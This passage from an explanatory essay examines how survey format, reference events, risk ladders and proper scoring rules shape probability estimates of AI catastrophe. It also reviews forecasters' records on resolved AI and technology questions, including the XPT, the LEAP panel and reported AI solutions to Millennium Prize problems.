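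Sun and LeBoeuf call this the low absolute likelihood effect. When no outcome is very likely, the result feels hard to foresee, and people follow a gut feeling or choose at random. The effect was weaker when the researchers encouraged people to focus on which outcome was most likely, and when people advised someone else instead of making their own prediction.

This matters for AI risk because most people think every kind of catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose respondents going by their own judgements would pick an AI catastrophe as more likely than a pandemic 80% of the time, but half of the answers are random. The share picking AI would fall to 65%, and its strength relative to the pandemic would fall from 4 to about 1.9. The two risks would look much closer in probability, although nobody's beliefs had changed.

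Question order can also affect predictions. *The prediction order effect* (Silverman and Barnea, 2024) reports six studies with 7,955 participants, in which people were more likely to predict improbable outcomes later in a series of predictions. This happened even when they could revise their answers or earn a reward for being right. A survey with many pairs should therefore put them in a different random order for each respondent.

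Asking people which event is more likely avoids the confusion with predictions but can favour familiar events. Fox and Levav (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people ranked the familiar event higher more often when asked which event was more likely than when asked to give each a probability. They think the comparison leads people to focus more on evidence for each event than on evidence against it, and that supporting evidence is easier to find for familiar events.

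The same bias also made people judge the familiar event more likely than the unfamiliar one *not* to happen. An AI researcher could make this mistake by judging an AI catastrophe both more likely to happen than a catastrophic pandemic and more likely not to happen. These judgements contradict each other, because the event that is more likely to happen must be less likely not to happen. Researchers can detect the problem by asking half of a survey's respondents which catastrophe is more likely to happen and the other half which is more likely not to happen. If a majority of each half chooses AI, familiarity is probably affecting the answers.

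## Comparing AI risk with rare events of known probability

A *reference event* is an event of roughly known probability, such as death by lightning, that a questioner shows people for comparison. It gives them something to compare a very small risk with, which a scale of whole percentages doesn't. It can also change their answers greatly. In the best-known case, a public sample's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. After the same people saw a list of reference events, their median estimate was 1 in 30 million.

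### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's public survey

The result comes from a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on global risks. For comparison, the institute also recruited ordinary people through the online platform Prolific. The tournament's report describes them as 912 college graduates.

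These people first answered in percentages, as the tournament's participants had. The researchers then went back to them with ten reference events, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the respondents gave the probability of each disaster as a "1-in-X" chance, filling in a value for X.

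| Median probability by 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" after seeing reference events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000 for all causes and 600,000 for AI. With eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and 1 in 30 million amounts to about 267. A government that would accept very expensive precautions based on the first estimate would accept hardly any based on the second.

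The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. This suggests that people's view of AI relative to other threats changed little even though their absolute estimates fell sharply, but ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals think.

### Separating the examples from the format

The second survey introduced examples and a new answer format at the same time. People were also answering for the second time, and may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

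Two readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought the format alone would lower the answers, because people mostly see percentages in settings like elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%, and odds in settings like lotteries. The other suspected the examples mattered more, and proposed giving one group rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group common examples as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a particular number on a die.

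A fuller experiment would randomly assign new participants to four groups, so that nobody answers twice. The table shows what each group's median estimate for AI extinction would be if one of the two changes alone had caused the whole drop.

| Format | Reference events | If only the examples matter | If only the format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | None | 2% | 2% |
| Percentage | Ten | 1 in 30 million | 2% |
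| 1 in X | None | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| 1 in X | Ten | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |

The truth is probably in between. If each change divided the answers by the same factor, both middle groups would have medians of about 1 in 39,000.

Asking for whole percentages or for "1 in X" odds can distort people's estimates. A person who thinks a risk is tiny but real has to overstate it in whole percentages, because there is no option between 0% and 1%. If X is a whole number, "1 in X" can't express probabilities between 50% and 100%, so a person who thinks extinction is likely has to understate the risk or claim certainty.

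### What the two answers could mean

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suspects that people's ordinary answers are too high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, Khan expressed optimism and then said "maybe like 15%". Someone who offers 15% as reassurance may mean "unlikely" rather than a credence of 0.15.

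Other surveys that asked for percentages give some support to this. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, mentions one of its earlier surveys, in which Americans' most common answer for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) also surveyed Americans and found 5% for extinction from *any* cause this century, a third of that median for AI alone. The samples and questions differed, but it would be surprising if two groups of the same public differed this much in their views about human extinction.

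The low answers have problems too. When the institute removed the rarest reference events from the list in a later follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or may just want to say that the risk is very low and use the bottom of whatever scale they have. Some of the tournament's forecasters went even lower when they could type any number. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, which taken literally means that no evidence could change their minds.

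The public's answer for all causes is also too low to be believable. If humanity faced a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction every 78 years, it would survive for about 1.2 billion years on average, roughly twice as long as animals have existed. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The public's answer is hundreds of times lower than this figure, which doesn't include any risk from AI.

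Psychologists have found that, in other settings, learning the small probability of each separate path to an outcome can make people judge the outcome less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. The XPT result is a median, so a few extreme answers can't explain it. At least half of the sample must have given 1 in 30 million or less for AI.

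Many of these people may have had no stable belief about the probability and worked one out from whatever the questioner showed them. A comparison without numbers would help show whether they did. Someone who believes 2% should think AI extinction by 2100 is about 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while someone who believes 1 in 30 million should think it is a hundred times less likely. The questioner can ask which is more likely, then show people both of their earlier answers and ask which one they stand by. If they can't choose, neither number should be used in a cost-benefit analysis.

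All this evidence comes from the public. When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried reference events on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting personally on the announcement, expected both groups to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A critic answered that a much smaller effect would still matter. If reference events divided the superforecasters' answers by 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the medians for AI would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000.

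### Whether 5% can mean one in a million

Critics have used the XPT result to question the 5% median in the ESPAI surveys of AI researchers, suggesting that people who enter 5% may mean something far smaller. Grace replies that someone who believes the probability is one in a million (0.0001%), and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, and it may fit the XPT data better than it first appears. At least half of the public sample must have answered 2% or less for AI the first time. If all of those people later answered 1 in 30 million or less, and everyone else kept their original answer, the median would still have fallen from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The two medians therefore don't show that anyone who answered 5% for AI meant one in a million. The institute questioned the same people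 twice, so it could check what those who first answered 5% or more answered the second time.

But people can misuse a percentage scale in ways other than rounding, as Khan's 15% suggests. Grace's next argument addresses misuse of the scale in general. If 5% means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? Many respondents gave these higher answers. She thinks it would be strange if the researchers' true beliefs included plenty of probabilities above 10% and few around 5%.

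A smooth distortion wouldn't leave such a gap. Suppose people pull every answer towards 50%, so that

stated odds = (true odds)^γ,

where the odds are p/(1 − p) and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller γ means a stronger pull. The table shows what a typed answer would mean under a moderate pull (γ = 0.5) and under one strong enough to turn one in a million into 5% (γ = 0.21).

| Typed answer | True credence, moderate pull | True credence, very strong pull |
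|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 20% | 5.9% | 1 in 670 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is hard to believe because it implies that a researcher who typed 10% was over thirty times as confident of disaster as one who typed 5%, and that people who typed 20% had 1 in 670 in mind. Grace's argument therefore works well against the claim that 5% means one in a million. It doesn't rule out the moderate pull, under which the median researcher's real credence would be about 0.3%.

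She also points out that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If a few examples of rare events corrected people's estimates, she would expect people who think about the question for longer to find such examples on their own and lower their numbers. This counts against the idea that 5% is a careless answer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the percentage scale, because people who decide that the risk is negligible probably stop thinking about it, which leaves the more worried ones in the thoughtful group. Reading about AI also gives people little practice in distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, and the thoughtful respondents used the same percentage scale as everyone else.

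Grace adds that, as far as she knows, the XPT effect has been seen only once, and that the prompted answers might not be the more reliable ones. Psychologists had already found a similar effect in the same direction with ordinary hazards, though the size of the XPT effect may well be unique.

### Risk ladders

A *risk ladder* lists familiar risks in order of likelihood so that people can judge where an unfamiliar one belongs. Researchers had studied ladders as a way to explain risks to the public, but not as a way to find out what the public believes. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments on the second use. Participants estimated the likelihood of various hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants saw a ladder in the first experiment, and some saw a set of comparison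 risks in the other two.

The ladder did not improve *consistency*. A chance of 1 in 50,000 is the same as 2 in 100,000, so the choice of scale shouldn't matter, but it strongly affected the size of people's estimates, and did so just as strongly among those who had seen the ladder or the comparison risks. The experiments also found no gain in *convergent validity*, meaning agreement between different measures of the same belief. People's numerical estimates correlated no better with their ratings of the same risks on other kinds of scale.

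Seeing comparison risks improved accuracy in one respect. People were less likely to grossly overestimate rare events, while their estimates for moderately likely and very likely hazards changed relatively little. If the comparisons had simply lowered all estimates, those for the more common hazards should have fallen about as much.

These results make it likely that both changes in the XPT survey contributed to the drop, since the scale and the comparison risks each affected answers in the experiments. They also give some support to Karger's view that ordinary answers about rare events are too high. But the participants presumably had some idea which of the hazards were rare, and the comparisons helped them express that idea as a smaller number. People disagree about whether an AI catastrophe belongs with the rare events. A method that lowers estimates will look accurate when researchers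 test it on deaths from lightning, but its estimate could still be far too low for a risk that really is 5%.

### Research on very small probabilities

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute and Avital Morris published a plan for research after the tournament, which included finding better ways to elicit very small probabilities. According to the plan, people mostly treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but give these events too much weight once someone asks about them. Asking about such an event therefore changes the belief the question is meant to measure.

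According to the plan, this matters for policy because some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, which is a thousand times smaller, governments should treat a forecast of the second as if it were the first. A reader of the plan replied that people will more often say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about events that unlikely. If that is right, the precautionary rule would add to an error people already make.

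The institute proposed to find out whether skilled forecasters with good incentives can make such distinctions. One test is whether their judgements are reliable, meaning that they don't contradict each other. Another uses simulated worlds, where the researchers can work out the true probability. They might write a computer game in which a disaster occurs once in 200,000 runs, let forecasters study the rules, and see whose estimates are closest to the true probability. The institute was also trying out comparisons with reference events such as a lightning strike, a method borrowed from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as brightness.

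Karger tried this on Luisa Rodriguez during their interview by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that allergic reactions to stings were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes, and changed the answer to about 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the correct figure as about 1 in 50,000. The reference event raised Rodriguez's estimate to well above the lightning figure, so Rodriguez did not just copy it. This is one anecdote, though, and Rodriguez knew something about allergies, while few people have comparable knowledge about the end of the world.

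By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment that used events whose frequency the researchers can check. The early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate low-probability forecasts than others. Karger warned that these results came from only a few hundred people and might not hold up.

A method that works for lightning and bee stings might not work for AI, because those events have long statistical records. Karger suggests moving to harder questions gradually. For example, there are records for estimating the chance that lightning will kill a random person in fifty years' time, but new technology could make them less relevant. If a method works for questions like this as well as for ordinary ones, there is more reason to trust it on questions with no record at all. The lack of a record is still a serious problem, and *Subjective-probability forecasts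 of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to forecast rare or unprecedented events.

### Designing a ladder for AI risk

A ladder for AI risk has to cover high probabilities as well as low ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median estimate after the event was 70%. A list running from a coin toss down to the birth of a president would have had no place for that answer and would have suggested to everyone else that the right answer was small. The ladder below gives each chance in both formats and mostly uses chance devices, whose probabilities nobody needs to look up.

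| Chance | Percentage | Reference event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 90% | Drawing a red ball from an urn with 9 red balls and 1 white |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | A coin landing heads |
| 1 in 6 | 17% | A die landing on five |
| 1 in 36 | 2.8% | Two dice both landing on six |
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% | Ten heads in a row |
| 1 in 7,776 | 0.013% | Five dice all landing on six |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.0003% | Death by lightning at some point in a person's life |
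| 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | A random newborn becoming US president |

This ladder still has more steps below 10% than above it, and people who tend to choose the middle of a list would answer between 0.1% and 3%. No arrangement avoids this problem completely, so researchers should measure it. They could randomly assign people to either the full ladder or one that stops at 1 in 7,776. If the median is lower with the full ladder, the difference shows how much the answers depend on the list.

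It also makes sense to record an estimate before showing respondents the ladder, because researchers can't tell from the later estimate alone whether the ladder changed it. Respondents can then do the comparisons one at a time, half starting from the top of the ladder and half from the bottom, and enter a second estimate only at the end.

Even if the numbers stay unstable, researchers can learn something useful by asking how high the risk would have to be before the respondent supported some action. When Coleman and colleagues asked this in percentages, participants put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to be the world's highest priority. Suppose the same people saw a ladder and lowered their estimate to 1 in 15 million. If they also lowered the threshold to 1 in 2.5 million, the estimate would still be a sixth of the threshold,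 and the ladder would have changed how they use numbers without changing what they want done. If they kept the threshold at 30%, they would now think the risk 4.5 million times too small for prevention to be the highest priority.

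## Proper scoring rules and the record on resolved AI questions

Urns, bisection and risk ladders help people state a credence, but they can't show whether it is a good one. That requires waiting for the result and grading the forecast against it. A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts so that people get the best expected score by stating their real credence.

Researchers mostly use two such rules. In both, r is the stated probability and a lower score is better.

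- The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't.
- The *logarithmic score* is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't.

A forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic scores are 1.20 and 0.36.

Suppose the forecaster's real credence is p. The expected Brier score is

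p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Nothing the forecaster says can change p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is smallest when r = p, so honesty is best. The expected logarithmic score is

−p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r),

and its slope is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)). The slope is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the lowest point is again at r = p.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty is the distance between r and the outcome (1 or 0), the expected penalty is p + r(1 − 2p). When p is below one half, the expected penalty falls as r decreases, so someone with a credence of 40% does best to say zero. A survey that graded answers about AI catastrophe this way would reward most respondents for reporting a probability of zero.

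### A paid score as a menu of bets

Suppose an experimenter pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. Choosing a probability then amounts to choosing a row from a menu.

| Stated probability | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 |
| 25% | $43.75 | $93.75 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 |
| 75% | $93.75 | $43.75 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 |

Each one-point step up the scale is a small bet on the event. Going from 30% to 31% adds $1.39 to the payment if the event happens and subtracts 61 cents if it doesn't, so the step is worth taking for anyone whose credence is above 30.5%. The step from 29% to 30% is worth taking for anyone whose credence is above 29.5%. A person with a credence of 30% should therefore take the first 30 bets and refuse the other 70.

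A score paid in money is a set of bets, so a catastrophe that devalues money distorts it just as it distorts the price of a betting ticket. When the question is about extinction, everyone earns the most by reporting 0%, whatever they believe.

Caution about money also distorts the answers. Someone who reports 50% gets $75 for certain, and a sufficiently cautious person will prefer that to any other row. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, give the example of a moderately cautious person who does best by reporting 34% when their credence is 30%, and 66% when it is 70%. Those errors are small, but the same person's errors become larger relative to the credence as the credence shrinks. The table assumes that this person values a payment of $x at x^0.57, which reproduces the two published figures, and that they consider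 the payment on its own instead of as a small addition to their wealth.

| Credence | Most attractive report |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 70% | 66% |

A panel of such people would overstate a 0.1% risk about sixfold while trying only to protect their earnings.

The standard remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives a higher chance of a fixed prize. In Harrison and colleagues' example, a participant states a 30% probability that a ball will be red. If it is red, they get a 51% chance of $50, and if it is white, a 91% chance. As with Karni's mechanism, their attitude to money makes no difference. Their report affects only their overall chance of winning, which is 1 minus their expected Brier score and is highest when they report honestly. Harrison and colleagues show that this also holds for many people who give small chances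 too much weight, as long as they prefer a higher overall chance to a lower one and can combine the chances of each colour and of winning the lottery into one overall chance.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a convenient way to run the lottery. A computer draws a random number, and the participant wins the prize if their prediction error is smaller than that number. If the error is measured by the Brier score and the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a participant with an error of 0.49 has a 51% chance of winning.

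Early tests of the lottery method had good results. Hossain and Okui's participants gave answers closer to the true probabilities with the lottery than with money. When Harrison and colleagues replaced money with lottery tickets, the reports shifted in the direction expected if participants were less cautious. The average report also matched the researchers' estimate of what people really believed, which was based on the paid group's answers and attitudes to risk.

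### Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's test

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether the lottery makes people honest in practice. They showed undergraduates in Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn and told them the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a random draw would pick the red one. The students then stated the probability of red, with an $8 prize at stake. Since they had just been told the right answer, any other answer was a misreport.

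One group saw exactly what chance of the prize each answer would give them. These students misreported often, and their false answers were biased towards 50%. Danz and colleagues' working paper reports an error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. Another group, who did the same task without the numbers, misreported much less often, and their errors had no systematic direction. A further group started without the numbers but could gradually work them out from the feedback after each round, and their misreporting rose from the second group's level to the first group's.

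The payoffs explain the temptation to report a probability closer to 50%. If a student who is 99% sure of red says 89% instead, their chance of winning rises from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue, and falls only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it is red. This looks worthwhile to anyone who doesn't weight each change by its probability, but it lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. When the researchers supplied a calculator that did the weighting, the bias towards 50% disappeared, although false answers remained common. In another version, the researchers removed the question about belief and simply asked students to choose among the pairs of lotteries. Most students still chose a pair nearer the centre than the best one.

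The bias can change what a study concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on men's and women's willingness to compete, using the lottery to measure how well participants thought they had done. When participants weren't shown the numbers, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, and this helped explain why more men chose to compete. The gap in confidence disappeared when participants were shown the numbers.

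A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* also found the bias towards the centre, but it reanalysed the original data, so it doesn't show that the result holds for other people. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which found that paid methods with better theoretical properties don't always produce better data than a plain unpaid question.

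The practical lesson is to tell forecasters that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize, without showing them the table of payoffs. But the students who did best didn't know the size of the incentives, so those incentives can't have kept them honest. They had little reason to lie, which is probably also true of most people who answer surveys about AI.

### Small probabilities

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. The expected cost of this tenfold error in Brier score is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. With the $8 prize, that is less than a tenth of a cent. The expected cost in logarithmic score is

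0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067.

The two scores use different units, so these penalties aren't directly comparable. It is fairer to compare each with the same rule's penalty for an error of 0.9 percentage points in the middle of the scale. Saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50% also carries a Brier penalty of 0.000081, but a logarithmic penalty of only about 0.00016. The logarithmic penalty is therefore about 40 times larger for the error near zero, while the Brier penalty is the same for both errors. For questions about rare disasters, the logarithmic rule is better.

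Neither rule reveals the tenfold error quickly. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, the second scores slightly better each time the event doesn't happen. A single occurrence cancels the lead built up over about 180 non-occurrences under the Brier rule and about 250 under the logarithmic rule. The next table shows how many independent questions must resolve without an occurrence before a statistical test at the usual 5% level can reject a stated probability as too high.

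| Stated probability | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The figure of 299 questions for 1% comes from solving 0.99^n = 0.05 and rounding up. Even if the true chance is 0.1% on every question, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 events will happen, and then the test needs 473 questions. The questions must also be independent, and questions about a single field rarely are. If AI improves faster than a forecaster expects, dozens of their forecasts about AI can fail together.

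The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens. This strongly deters forecasters from assigning 0% on questions about elections, but it can't penalize the seven XPT forecasters who gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, because nobody would be left to score them if they were wrong.

### The XPT's first 38 results

The XPT asked 172 questions in 2022, some with early deadlines, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Those 38 covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the 169 participants did.

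Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of the superforecaster and expert groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than the educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

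However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

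Both groups did badly on the AI questions. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Probability given to what happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
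|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On all four questions, the experts gave the actual result at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters did. Under the logarithmic rule, these advantages add up to ln 65, so the results were about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. This would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how quickly AI would improve, so someone who was wrong about that would be wrong on all four. If we count the four as one question and use each group's average probability, the experts' advantage shrinks to a factor of about 2.5.

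The climate questions raise another doubt about the experts' advantage. Both groups expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. That optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the AI results may show little about who understood AI better.

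### How LEAP's forecasts have moved

LEAP's panel has now forecast twice where AI will stand by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The table gives the average expected level, as reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, among people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

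| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and ended up close to the experts' initial forecasts. Individual forecasts changed more than the averages suggest: 15% of the participants raised theirs by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

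People should change their minds when they learn something, so a revision doesn't prove that the old forecast was careless. But a coherent forecaster can't *expect* to revise upwards, because anyone who expects to have a higher credence next year should raise it now. A long run of upward revisions would therefore show that the panel reacts too slowly to news about AI.

One forecast from the same survey was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant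 that more than four-fifths of the growth experts had expected by December had occurred in less than three weeks.

The panel's longer forecasts will be harder to grade. The median expert gives an 80% probability that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panellists agree, the median expert thinks it is as likely to happen by 2050 as after. Treating the two medians as one person's view gives a 40% chance by 2050. The panellists will settle the question by vote, so forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

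### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports the probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave for AI solving another, or substantially helping to. The median expert gave 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The median superforecaster gave 20.5% by 2030.

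AI produced two solutions in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, and included a computer-checkable version of the proof. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the computer-checkable proof is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

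Even after the first of these results, few people expected the second so soon. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% probability that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. If an event forecast at 10% happens, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.3, against 0.25 and 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. One such miss is weak evidence, since events given well-calibrated 10% forecasts happen a tenth of the time. It is stronger evidence when combined with the Olympiad, the three language tests and METR's measurement, which were all surprises in the same direction.

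The original LEAP question, however, has no answer yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so. Its rules require a published solution, general acceptance among mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution published by the end of 2028 could just meet the 2030 deadline. But the award for the Poincaré conjecture, the one earlier case, came seven years after publication.

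The question also depends on whether five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important, and unlikely without AI. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is right, the specialists might say that proving the hypothesis didn't need AI, although the Navier–Stokes solution could still settle the question.

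The mathematics is already done, so the scores for the 2030 forecasts depend on how quickly the Clay institute's committee acts. If it acts too late for the question to resolve yes, the median expert's 20.4% will receive a Brier score of 0.04, and Mayland's more far-sighted 40% will receive a worse score of 0.16. If it acts in time, the scores will be 0.63 and 0.36, respectively.

Mayland used the same rules to put his forecast for 2027 at 2%, and said he finds such details satisfying to discover because they improve his score. He was right to use them, since forecasters who miss them will lose points. But scores on questions like this partly measure how carefully people read the rules, which doesn't help them judge whether AI could escape human control.

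Mayland's 40% for 2030 rested mainly on how seriously he took Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A different company solved one first, about 20 months later. Hassabis was therefore much closer to being right than the panel's medians suggested, but one success is little evidence that company leaders are reliable, since they make many predictions and benefit when people believe them.

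### Cooke's method

Analysts can also use scores to decide whose opinion counts on questions that nobody can grade yet. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known method in 1991. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For every question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

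The three values cut the range into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The expert's *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would miss these proportions by at least as much as the expert did. To calculate it for N seed questions, the analyst takes the share s of answers that landed in each part and the share q that should have, and computes

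2N × Σ s ln(s/q).

A chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom converts this into a probability.

The analyst also gives each expert an *information score*, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off. The table shows three imaginary experts who answered ten seed questions, with invented information scores and no cut-off.

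| | True answers in the four parts | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Cara | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 46% |
| Bob | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.4% |

Bob's ranges are the narrowest, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, when he should have expected one. His narrow ranges can't make up for this, because calibration scores differ between experts by factors of hundreds, while information scores usually differ by much less. An expert can't gain by giving very wide ranges either, since too few misses also lower the calibration score when there are enough questions. Over a long series of questions, experts earn the most weight by giving their honest values, so the method works as a proper scoring rule.

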